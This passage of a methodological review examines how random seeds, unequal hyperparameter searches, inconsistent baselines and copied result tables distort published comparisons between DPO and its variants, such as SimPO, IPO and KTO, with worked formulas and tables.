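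Failed runs probably explain the most extreme result of Zhou and colleagues too. On the SuperGLUE version of RTE, a two-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. They label this figure a variance, but their formula takes the square root. Three runs near 85% and two near 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, would produce about those numbers. On QQP, a much larger dataset about duplicate questions, the standard deviation was 0.07. A 2020 study of weight initialization and data order by Dodge and colleagues had already reported that models of this generation were sensitive to the seed.

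### How many runs a comparison needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate how many seeds each of two methods would need with a standard formula:

$$n\;\gtrsim\;2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference between the methods and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. The value $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_\beta=1.28$ gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The factor of 2 appears because both averages are uncertain.

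For the 6.3-point difference that they call their largest effect, each method needs $2\times(3.24\times4.4/6.3)^2\approx10.2$ runs, which rounds up to 11. For a 3.2-point difference, the same formula gives 39.7, or 40 runs, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. They could not do that many runs in either case.

These numbers are also uncertain, because three runs are too few to estimate $\sigma$ precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval for $\sigma$ of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point difference would take 3 runs per method at the lower end of that interval and 406 at the upper end.

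### Seeds in preference optimization

Repeated runs are less common for preference optimization, and the amount of variation they show differs widely. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* fixed a data sampler bug that had hidden the variation between seeds, then retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds per method. The standard deviations on GSM8K were 0.22 points for IPO, 0.61 for DPO, 1.77 for KTO and 1.78 for SimPO.

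The DPO figure is about a quarter of the 2.27 points from the five-seed experiment, with the same model size and the same test. The two figures are compatible, since three runs with a standard deviation of 0.61 are consistent with a true value anywhere from 0.3 to 3.8. But they lead to very different experiments. The formula gives these numbers of runs per method:

| Standard deviation between seeds | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 4-point difference |
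|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (DPO, three seeds) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.27 (DPO, five seeds) | 109 | 28 | 7 |
| 4.4 (Greek SFT, three seeds) | 407 | 102 | 26 |

The smallest entries are too low, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known.

Two DPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.45% and 12.43%. The paper takes this difference as a sign that stability may depend on model size, but two runs are weak evidence for that.

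In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reconstructing sequences of physical events, two SimPO runs on a 9-billion-parameter model both scored 57.2%. Two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. SimPO's lead is much larger than the gap between runs of either method, so it is unlikely to be due to the random seed. The KTO runs differed more on some parts of the test than in total. They scored 35.0% and 41.5% on sequences of four events, but both scored 14.5% on sequences of six. A paper that highlighted the four-event result from a single run could have been wrong by several points.

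Some gains are far larger than the variation between seeds. CU-DPO's gain over DPO was 10 to 15 times the standard deviation across three seeds, for every combination of model and dataset. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO raised one score by 0.089 over SFT, and the standard deviation of that gain across five seeds was 0.010. This second result measures the effect of using DPO at all, which is usually easier to detect than a difference between two versions of DPO.

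Khorasani and colleagues provide a more worrying case. They repeated three earlier versions of their method with a second seed, on a 1-billion-parameter model and 800 prompts, and compared each version with a DPO model trained with the same seed. The win rates differed between seeds by at most 0.7 points, which they cite as evidence of stability. The average gains in reward-model score were much less stable:

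| Version | Gain, seed 42 | Gain, seed 17 |
|---|---|---|
| EMA-joint prompt AO | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| EMA-joint prompt WR | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Entropy-CF prompt WR | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The 95% intervals for all three methods' gains over DPO included zero with seed 42, but none did with seed 17, so by this measure, whether the methods appeared to beat DPO depended on the seed. All three gains rose together, and the three comparisons at a given seed share one DPO run. A weak DPO run at seed 17 would explain this pattern, and it would make any number of variants look good at once.

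There is some evidence that DPO reduces the variation left by earlier training. *DiaWhisper-DPO* (2026) describes a model that transcribes speech and identifies who is speaking. Before DPO, its accuracy at identifying speakers ranged from 0.41 to 0.79 across three seeds. Afterwards it averaged 0.973, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Scores that close to the maximum have little room to vary, but the standard deviation also fell from 0.052 to 0.005 on a second dataset, where the average was only 0.757. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally reduced sensitivity to the seed across three models. Neither result transfers directly to the usual chat benchmarks. None of these studies measures how much an AlpacaEval win rate varies between seeds, although much of the case for DPO variants rests on that score.

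### What papers report

Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Bethard of 85 computational linguistics papers. More than half used random seeds in ways Bethard considered risky, and 24 relied on a single fixed seed. There seems to be no similar count for papers on DPO variants. Among individual papers, CU-DPO used three seeds, while Khorasani and colleagues used one for their main results.

Researchers use one seed mainly because additional training runs are expensive. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on pretraining, reports one run per configuration, cites other recent studies that do the same, and explains that the computing budget went to tuning instead. This can be reasonable, since a lack of tuning may lower a method's score far more than an unlucky seed would. But readers then have to guess the variance between seeds or take an estimate from a different experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos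 recommend repeating one configuration before testing any changes, which took them one additional training run.

### Paired seeds

Researchers can sometimes compare two methods more precisely with the same number of runs by using the same seeds for both. In this paired comparison, the runs with the new loss and with DPO start from the same adapter weights and use the same preference pairs in the same order. Researchers then analyze the difference between the two results for each seed, so any benefit that both methods get from a particular data order cancels out.

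Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out the saving. For methods A and B with $n$ seeds each, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds. With equal standard deviations, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by $1-\rho$. At a correlation of 0.8, the 109 runs per method in the table above would become 22. At zero, pairing changes nothing, and a negative correlation makes it worse than using separate seeds.

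Sharma tested this on a simulated economy with 22 seeds and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99, possibly because the seed determined which of a few broad tax regimes the simulation settled into and the policy under test only adjusted the details. This result doesn't establish whether fine-tuning behaves the same way.

Two studies of reinforcement learning on language models differ on whether pairing runs by seed makes the measured gain less noisy. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a new method beat GRPO, a standard algorithm, by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with about 0.76 expected from independent runs with the same spread. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61, compared with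 0.47 expected from independent runs. Pairing clearly didn't help in the second study, though three seeds are too few to establish that the two methods' scores are negatively correlated.

Using the same data order for DPO and a variant should help when comparing them. Losses that behave almost identically early in training should respond to a given data order in much the same way, so the correlation between their results should be highest for the variants that differ least from DPO. Those variants also need the most runs to compare. The experiments above don't test the prediction about correlation.

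*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends pairing but overstates the gain. It gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A+\sigma_B$, but variances add, so the correct formula is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$. For two methods with a standard deviation of 2.27 points each, the result is 3.2 points, not 4.5.

Pairing also has a drawback when there are few seeds. With three seeds, it leaves three differences for estimating the spread instead of six separate scores, so a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors to either side instead of 2.8. In the visual-reasoning study, the paired interval for the gain runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points, while an unpaired one would run from about 2.4 to 3.9. With three seeds, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between the two methods' scores is above roughly 0.6, but with ten seeds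 a correlation of about 0.15 is enough.

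## Tuning effort and the choice of the best run

Researchers usually train a method at several settings and report the best score, so the score depends on how many settings they tried and how well the range suited the method. Running more seeds doesn't remove this effect, because a baseline with the wrong learning rate will score badly with every seed.

### What the settings do

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model, and the number of epochs sets how many times training goes through the preference pairs. Too little training leaves the model close to where it began, but too much also hurts performance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* that AlpacaEval win rates rise and then fall as training continues. Meng and colleagues tried one to three epochs in preliminary runs and chose one epoch for every method.

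SimPO's margin $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the better answer should be. When Meng and colleagues set it to zero on Mistral-7B (Base), SimPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8%, compared with 15.1% for DPO, so most of SimPO's lead came from a setting that DPO doesn't have. On Mistral-7B (Instruct), the same change removed only 1.2 points of a 5.3-point lead.

Beta is the hardest setting to compare because it multiplies a different quantity in each loss. The table uses the earlier example pair, after training, with answers of 100 and 80 tokens. The last column gives the values Ahrabian and colleagues found worked best.

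| Method | Quantity that beta multiplies | Its value for the pair | Product at beta 0.1 | Useful beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Difference in log-ratios | 10 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| LN-DPO | Difference in log-ratios per token | 0.12 | 0.012 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| SimPO | Difference in log-probabilities per token | 0.23 | 0.023 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

Dividing the beta of a per-token loss by the typical answer length gives a roughly equivalent DPO beta. With 100-token answers, a SimPO beta of 2 corresponds to a DPO beta of about 0.02, and a SimPO beta of 0.1 to about 0.001. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) started every method, including SimPO, at a beta of 0.1 and searched no higher than 0.5, whereas the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried for SimPO was 2.

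In IPO, beta sets a target margin, so a value chosen for DPO doesn't carry over to IPO either. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses a beta of 0.1 for both DPO and IPO because the original IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. By the approximation derived earlier, IPO at 0.1 behaves early in training like DPO at 0.4, which is four times the value the paper uses for DPO.

Beta also interacts with the learning rate, since both affect the size of DPO's updates. Kruzhilov points out that we can't tell which beta is better from the loss, because the loss depends only on beta times the margin. A margin of 10 with beta at 0.1 and a margin of 100 with beta at 0.01 both give a loss of 0.313, although the second model has moved much further from the reference model.

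### How much the settings matter

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with plain DPO on grids of learning rates and betas. They scored the models on eleven benchmarks, including an Elo rating, which converts a judge's pairwise verdicts into a single scale. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting was 295 Elo points above the worst, equivalent to a win rate of 84.5% in direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst settings scored below the SFT model.

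Each setting had one seed, so some of the 295-point gap is due to luck. Among 16 equally good settings, the best and worst would differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average. But luck can't easily explain why the rankings of nine shared settings agreed across the three largest models, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.82.

Good settings transferred poorly between model sizes and datasets. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, judged on all benchmarks together, was the worst of the nine for the 4-billion one. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine on one preference dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback. Validation loss was also a poor guide to choosing a setting. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest loss, its chat score was on average 62% of the way from the best setting's score to the worst's.

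A new method's own settings can matter just as much. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* tried five values of the extra setting in each of its two methods, keeping beta and the learning rate at standard DPO values. Win rates ranged from 2.4% to 23.5% for ML-RDPO and from 11.7% to 23.4% for RDPO. The SFT model scored 15.1%, so a poor choice could make the model worse than it was before preference training. The best values were different for another family of models.

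Some tasks are less sensitive. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases and found only modest differences across learning rates and betas. That task has a fixed set of correct labels, and training started from a model that already performed it well. A model can go wrong in many more ways in open-ended chat.

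### A gain from nothing

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score at each setting is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The best of $k$ draws lies below a value $v$ only if all $k$ do, which has probability $\Phi(v)^k$, where $\Phi(v)$ is the chance that one draw lies below $v$. The expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean, is therefore

$$E_k=\int v\;k\,\Phi(v)^{k-1}\,\varphi(v)\,dv$$

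where $\varphi$ is the normal density. It grows quickly at first and then slowly:

| Settings tried | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 0 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.23 |

Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of beta and margin for SimPO and five betas for DPO. If the methods were identical, we would still expect SimPO's best score to be 0.79 standard deviations higher, because it was chosen from more settings. With a standard deviation of 3 points across settings, that is a lead of 2.4 points, about the size of many published gains.

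Real settings aren't independent, since a beta of 1.0 and a beta of 1.5 produce similar models. If every pair of settings has correlation $r$, all the figures in the table are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. The gap between 24 and five settings falls to 0.56 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.25 at 0.9. Running every setting at the same eight pairs of learning rate and epoch count would also narrow the gap. The comparison would then be between 192 runs and 40, and the gap for independent draws would be 0.57 standard deviations.

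Repeating the runs removes part of such a gap. In the GSM8K example, the seed and the choice of questions together gave a single score a standard error of 2.7 points. Suppose the true quality of the settings also varies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best of 24 beats the best of five by 3.0 points on average. Retraining both winners with new seeds and testing them on new questions would halve the expected gap to 1.5 points. That remainder is a real difference between two trained models, but it comes from the longer search and would appear even between two copies of the same method.

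Unequal grids are common. The next table counts combinations of method-specific settings, leaving out the learning rate.

| Source | DPO | SimPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 3 | 12 | 12 (SimPO) |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 5 | 24 | 6 (LN-DPO) |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | 3 | 15 | 15 (N-DPO) |
| Khorasani and colleagues | 1 | 4 | 3 |

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports more tuning for its own method, N-DPO, than for DPO. N-DPO has a second setting in addition to DPO's beta, and the search covered three values of one and five of the other, or 15 combinations. Khorasani and colleagues list no search for DPO and keep its beta at 0.05. They chose settings on 500 prompts kept separate from the test prompts, which guards against picking settings that happen to suit the test prompts. But tuning and final training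 both used seed 42, so the chosen settings may have scored well partly because of that seed.

The other methods in the SimPO paper provide a partial check on whether a longer search could explain SimPO's original lead of 3.8 to 6.4 points over DPO. R-DPO also had 12 combinations but scored 3.6 to 4.8 points below SimPO, and SLiC-HF had 16 but scored below DPO in all four set-ups, so extra attempts alone didn't produce high scores. However, many of R-DPO's combinations may have been useless, which weakens the check. When the better answer is 100 tokens longer, even the smallest length setting in the grid adds 5 to the value inside $\sigma$, which cuts the pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.007.

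### Equal at the peak

The study by Ahrabian and colleagues is unusual in also examining the settings that didn't give the best results. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, then tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF and scored the answers with an independent reward model. They tuned the SFT model first, then tuned DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO by varying each method's own settings, the learning rate, and the number of epochs (one or three). The experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU hours, or two weeks on the whole 256-GPU cluster.

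At their best settings, the three methods had nearly equal average rewards, with SimPO 2.7% above DPO and LN-DPO 0.3% above. In direct comparisons, SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5%, while LN-DPO's won 49.5% and lost 49.0%. SimPO had almost five times as many combinations of settings to choose from, so picking the best run should have favoured it. Its small lead is therefore stronger evidence that the methods perform similarly at their best than the same lead would be after an equal search.

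The methods differed more when Ahrabian and colleagues compared the models at the 75th percentile of each method's runs, where a quarter of the settings do better. DPO beat SimPO on 44.3% of prompts there, down from 47.5% when the best runs were compared. They call DPO's decline sharp, although on this measure it is about three points. Many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model at all. Lower betas gave DPO higher but more variable scores, while SimPO's scores varied relatively little with beta and the margin. They recommend starting with SimPO for someone who can't run a broad search.

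This recommendation depends on how wide the grids were, because adding poor values to a grid lowers the 75th percentile of its scores without changing the best score. DPO's betas ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran from 1.0 to 2.5, a factor of 2.5. Ahrabian and colleagues widened each range until scores levelled off or became extremely variable. This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't make the ranges equally wide by any measure. They also took SimPO's starting range from Meng and colleagues' original paper, so the search benefited from earlier tuning. The study covers one model, one pair of datasets and one judge.

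### Scores as a function of budget

A fairer comparison shows how good the best run is likely to be after one attempt, two attempts, and so on. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to estimate this from a search that researchers have already run. If they chose the settings at random, the expected best score after $n$ attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\Big(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\Big)$$

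Here $\hat P$ is the share of observed scores at or below $v$, or strictly below it. The bracketed term is the probability that the best of $n$ attempts scores exactly $v$.

The ranking of two methods can change along this curve. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random settings each of logistic regression (a simple classifier) and a neural network on a test of sentiment in film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 attempts, but the network overtook it with more. Two researchers who tried five and 50 settings could therefore correctly report opposite winners.

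In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out that the formula's estimates are too low on average, because it draws from the observed scores with replacement and can pick the same run twice. In one simulation with 25 runs per method, this error reversed the ranking of the methods at budgets of 20 to 25 runs. Nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20. The paper's correction averages the maximum score over every possible set of $n$ different runs.

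The five win rates that *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* gives for each method are enough for a small example. Treating the five settings as random draws, the corrected formula gives these expected win rates, in per cent:

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-RDPO | 16.4 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| RDPO | 16.8 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 23.4 |

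Either method is expected to gain less than two points over the SFT model's 15.1 with one attempt, and about eight with the best of five. (The original formula would put ML-RDPO's expected best of five at 22.1.) The differences between the two methods are within the test's standard error of about 1.4 points per score, but the increase from one attempt to five is much larger.

### Weak baselines and matched searches

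Meng and colleagues warned in 2024 that earlier work may have underestimated the importance of tuning and reported baselines below their potential. Ahrabian and colleagues say that papers usually compare the best version of a new method with a baseline at fixed default settings.

One remedy is to tune every method with the same search. For each method they compared in *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the best beta or margin at a fixed learning rate, then fixed that value and searched over learning rates. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* also uses a staged search, starting with the learning rate. Searching in stages takes fewer runs than trying every combination, because the runs in each stage are added rather than multiplied. But it can miss the best combination when the best beta depends on the learning rate, and Mahadik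 and colleagues recommend searching the two together.

Tuning every method by the same procedure can still favour one if the search range leaves out another's best values. Chen and colleagues searched learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$, while Meng and colleagues searched from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. Both used prompts from UltraFeedback, a Mistral-7B chat model, a batch size of 128 and one epoch, yet their ranges overlap only at $10^{-6}$. Meng and colleagues chose a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for SimPO on that model, which is below the range Chen and colleagues searched.

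Using published settings doesn't solve the problem either. *GAW-PO* mostly uses them for its baselines, but one baseline didn't learn at its published learning rate and needed twice that value. Khorasani and colleagues state that their baselines are "not exhaustively retuned". In their tests, β-DPO won 8.6% of comparisons with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, and its answers were more than twice as long. They had tried three values of its adaptation setting on a 1-billion-parameter model. With that setting at zero, β-DPO reduces to ordinary DPO on a filtered batch, so the low score more likely reflects unsuitable settings or an unstable run than a bad idea.

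The result is awkward because β-DPO is supposed to need less tuning. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists it among methods designed to reduce or remove sensitivity to hyperparameters. *ξ-DPO* (2026) aims to reduce this sensitivity in SimPO, whose beta and margin it describes as hard to set. Such methods need testing across many settings, because a single best score can't show that a method is easier to tune.

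Developers building a model have good reasons to tune some methods more than others. *Tulu 3* (2024) found that only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting checkpoint, and therefore tuned that method further. This is an efficient way to produce a good model, but the final score doesn't show what the rejected methods could have achieved with the same tuning.

### Peak, default or budget

Comparing methods at their peak is meant to show what each loss can achieve, which suits a developer who will train one important model and can run a long search. The grids must be wide enough to contain each method's best setting, and a winning value at the edge suggests the grid was too narrow. In the SimPO paper, the chosen margin was the highest value in the grid for one Mistral model and the lowest for the other. Mahadik and colleagues had the same problem with DPO, where the lowest beta they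 tried was the best at every model size.

A comparison at published defaults is closer to what someone would get by downloading the code and running it once. It measures the combined effect of the loss and the recommended settings, and it favours methods that were tuned on a similar model and dataset. The reversals that Mahadik and colleagues found between datasets make such a ranking hard to generalize.

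Ahrabian and colleagues argue for a fixed budget because most practitioners can run only a limited search. But "budget" can mean a number of runs or an amount of computation. According to Meng and colleagues, SimPO takes about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation, so five SimPO runs take about as long as four DPO runs. The difference is much larger for the method of Khorasani and colleagues, which trains five auxiliary models before the final one. At 8 billion parameters, the auxiliary models take 1,133 updates and the final model takes 150. The total of 1,283 updates is enough for eight full DPO runs at different settings, and the best of eight independent draws is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and call for comparisons at equal total computation.

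Tuning a baseline properly may also take less compute than a full grid search. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after about 30% of training with the final ranking, and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 across the five model sizes. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end.

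## Baselines and benchmarks that change between papers

Equal tuning makes a comparison fairer within one paper, but results from different papers are comparable only if "DPO" means the same thing in each, and it often doesn't. Researchers regenerate the training pairs, change the model that labels them, run different code, or copy scores from earlier tables. The benchmarks change too, because companies retire the models that act as judges.

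### One baseline, many scores

A common baseline is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 2024 chat model, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 40.3% for this baseline on AlpacaEval 2. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, repeated the training on the pairs that Meng and colleagues had released. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, had the model write new answers and scored them with ArmoRM, the stronger of the two reward models in the SimPO paper.

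| Source | Training pairs | DPO score |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Best and worst of 5 answers, PairRM labels | 40.3 |
| Meng and colleagues | Best and worst of 5 answers, ArmoRM labels | 48.2 |
| Sun | Pairs from the SimPO paper | 41.8 |
| Xiao, Ye and colleagues | Best and worst of 5 new answers, ArmoRM labels | 45.2 |
| Xiao, Ye and colleagues | Best and worst of 400 new answers, ArmoRM labels | 42.0 |

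Sun's figure matches the original to within the noise of the test. The full range is 7.9 points, wider than most published gains over DPO.

*MaPPO* (2025), which adds prior knowledge about rewards to DPO, reports a much lower baseline of 22.5 for the same starting model. This figure may be a raw win rate, since the column is labelled only "AlpacaEval 2.0", but that wouldn't explain the gap, because the raw win rate in the SimPO paper was 37.9. The *MaPPO* baseline scores 22.4 on Arena-Hard, almost exactly what Meng and colleagues measured before any preference training (22.3). The new method raises the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.9 points to 28.4, still 12 points below plain DPO in the SimPO paper.

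Papers can also report very different win rates for nearly the same result because they compare against different opponents. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* reports a 64.5% win rate for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, measured against the instruction-tuned baseline model instead of GPT-4 Turbo. In the SimPO paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 26.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before DPO and 40.3% after. The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly convert these figures into a win rate against the starting model. DPO raised the log-odds of winning, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, from −1.05 to −0.39, and a gain of about 0.65 corresponds to a win rate of 66% against the starting model, close to the reported 64.5%. The conversion assumes that the judge's preferences are consistent across opponents, which may not be true.

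Some of the disagreement exists before training starts. Xiao, Ye and colleagues scored the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 23.8, which is 2.2 points lower than Meng and colleagues did. Both groups used the same public model, so the difference must come from how they generated and judged its answers. They sampled at slightly different temperatures (a setting for how random the model's word choices are), 0.8 and 0.9, and sampling also adds noise. With five answers per prompt and ArmoRM labels, DPO added 21.5 points in Xiao, Ye and colleagues' paper and 22.2 in Meng and colleagues'. The DPO scores differ by 3.0 points, but the gains differ by only 0.7.

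The Llama-3-8B (Base) set-up should be easier to reproduce, because the model, the SFT data and the preference pairs are all public. Qu and colleagues followed it and trained most of the same methods:

| Method | Meng and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| R-DPO | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 16.9 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 8.6 |
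| ORPO | 12.2 | 6.4 |

The two papers' DPO scores are one point apart, but IPO and ORPO each score 5.8 points lower in the newer paper, where ORPO falls below the model it started from. Much of this difference may be due to tuning, since Qu and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, while Meng and colleagues searched four rates for each method.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses the same set-up but reports a length-controlled win rate of only 9.4 for DPO. An unsuitable beta could explain the low score, since DPO's score in Qu and colleagues' experiments fell from 19.2 at a beta of 0.01 to 8.7 at 0.1. Alternatively, the table's raw and length-controlled columns may be swapped. The raw win rate is well above the length-controlled rate for both the DPO model (16.8 against 9.4) and the SFT model (10.2 against 3.7), whereas in the three other papers with results for this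 set-up, the length-controlled rate is higher for both models.

### Pairs, labels and starting models

Better preference labels help some methods far more than others. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM as the reward model for labeling, IPO gained 11.2 points and ORPO 9.6, but KTO gained only 1.0. KTO went from 4.6 points ahead of ORPO to 4.0 points behind. Two papers that used different reward models could therefore rank KTO and ORPO in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

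The choice of answer pairs matters even more. Xiao, Ye and colleagues generated 400 answers to each prompt, scored them all, and chose pairs from different points in the distribution of scores. They kept the model, the reward model and the DPO loss the same.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4 |
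| Highest score | Lowest score | 42.0 |
| Highest score | Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | Two standard deviations below the mean | 50.7 |

Pairs of two very good answers gave the model little to learn from. Pairing the best answer with the worst, the usual choice, also scored 8.7 points below the best result. The worst of 400 answers is an extreme outlier, usually much more so than the worst of five, and Xiao, Ye and colleagues think the model overfits to such cases. This is why sampling more answers lowered the conventional baseline's score from 45.2 to 42.0.

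Papers that use the same SFT dataset can still start from different models. Meng and colleagues trained on UltraChat for one epoch at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. Pan and colleagues trained on it for three epochs at a tenth of that rate, with smaller batches and a different code library.

Chat templates are another source of error. A template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer, and a model can perform much worse with markers it wasn't trained on. This may explain why two papers disagree about DPO's effect on mathematics. Using labels from the reward model ArmoRM, Meng and colleagues found that DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 68.7 to 54.5. Xiao, Ye and colleagues used the same starting model, reward model and number of answers, but found that the score rose from 75.1 to 76.9. Meng and colleagues list a template mismatch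 during testing as one possible cause of such drops, along with the training data and the hyperparameters.

### The code behind a name

Papers also use the name DPO for different losses. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a small Llama model with the usual loss, which sums log-probabilities over the whole answer. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, a loss that Ahrabian and colleagues called LN-DPO. The beta for OLMo 2 is 5.0. With 100-token answers, that corresponds to about 0.05 in ordinary DPO, so copying 5.0 into the usual loss would make beta about 100 times too large. The Llama recipe also cuts off text beyond the length limit, while the OLMo 2 recipe discards the whole pair.

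The choice between summing and averaging log-probabilities once changed a published ranking. In January 2024, Hugging Face's developers compared DPO, IPO and KTO using their TRL library. After consulting IPO's inventors, they found that their code summed the log-probabilities over each answer when it should have averaged them. They corrected the code and repeated the experiments, and IPO matched DPO and beat KTO on paired data.

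This matters so much for IPO because it can reverse the direction of the update, as the example pair from earlier shows. With beta at 0.1, the target margin is 5. The loss therefore pushes the summed margin down from 10, but pushes the averaged margin up from $0.02-(-0.10)=0.12$.

A paper's printed formula doesn't always show which version of a loss the researchers used. Meng and colleagues print IPO with summed log-ratios, but they trained with code built on TRL, whose corrected IPO loss uses averages. This might help explain why IPO trailed DPO in their experiments but came first in those of Gorbatovski and colleagues. Unequal tuning could also explain this, and readers would need the code and settings for each run to tell the two explanations apart.

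### Copied tables

Copying a baseline's published results avoids having to train it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, introduced Selective DPO, which trains only on the pairs that are easier for a model. They say they borrowed results for DPO and several variants from the SimPO paper "to ensure consistency". On Llama-3-8B, the rows for the SFT model and nine preference methods match that paper to the last digit. These include the row for SimPO itself, although they describe rerunning its code on Llama.

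Selective DPO scored 24.9 there, 6.7 points above the borrowed DPO score. A gap like this includes the effect of any differences in how the two research groups trained and tested their models, as well as the effect of the method. The borrowed score is probably fair here. Gao and colleagues also report two versions of DPO that correct for wrong labels, neither of which appears in the SimPO paper. These scored 19.1 and 17.7, on either side of the borrowed 18.2.

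Copying also spreads mistakes. The SimPO paper gives its Llama-3-8B (Base) results twice, in a main table and in a more detailed one, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores of three methods have moved between rows:

| Length-controlled / raw win rate | Main table | Detailed table |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 12.1 / 10.1 | 10.8 / 8.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 12.3 / 13.7 | 12.1 / 10.1 |
| CPO | 10.8 / 8.1 | 12.3 / 13.7 |

The detailed table is more likely to be right. It lists much longer answers for CPO than for the other two, and long answers tend to push the raw rate above the length-controlled one, as they did for CPO in both Instruct set-ups. Gao and colleagues copied the main table, so their paper also ranks CPO last. Both rankings probably come from the same typing error, so the two papers are not separate evidence against CPO.

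The improvement Xiao, Ye and colleagues report depends heavily on whether the baseline is copied or newly run. Their method pairs the highest-scoring of 400 answers with a moderately bad one and reaches 49.1. That is 0.9 points above the DPO score copied from the SimPO paper, 3.9 above their own DPO run with five answers, and 7.1 above their own run with the best and worst of 400. To their credit, they print the copied score next to their own 400-answer baseline. One table also lists the starting Llama-3-8B-Instruct model at 16.58, probably by mistake, since another table gives that score to a different, DPO-trained model.

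### What a win rate measures

If each of the 805 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 ended in a plain win or loss, DPO's raw win rate of 37.9% in the SimPO paper would have a standard error of

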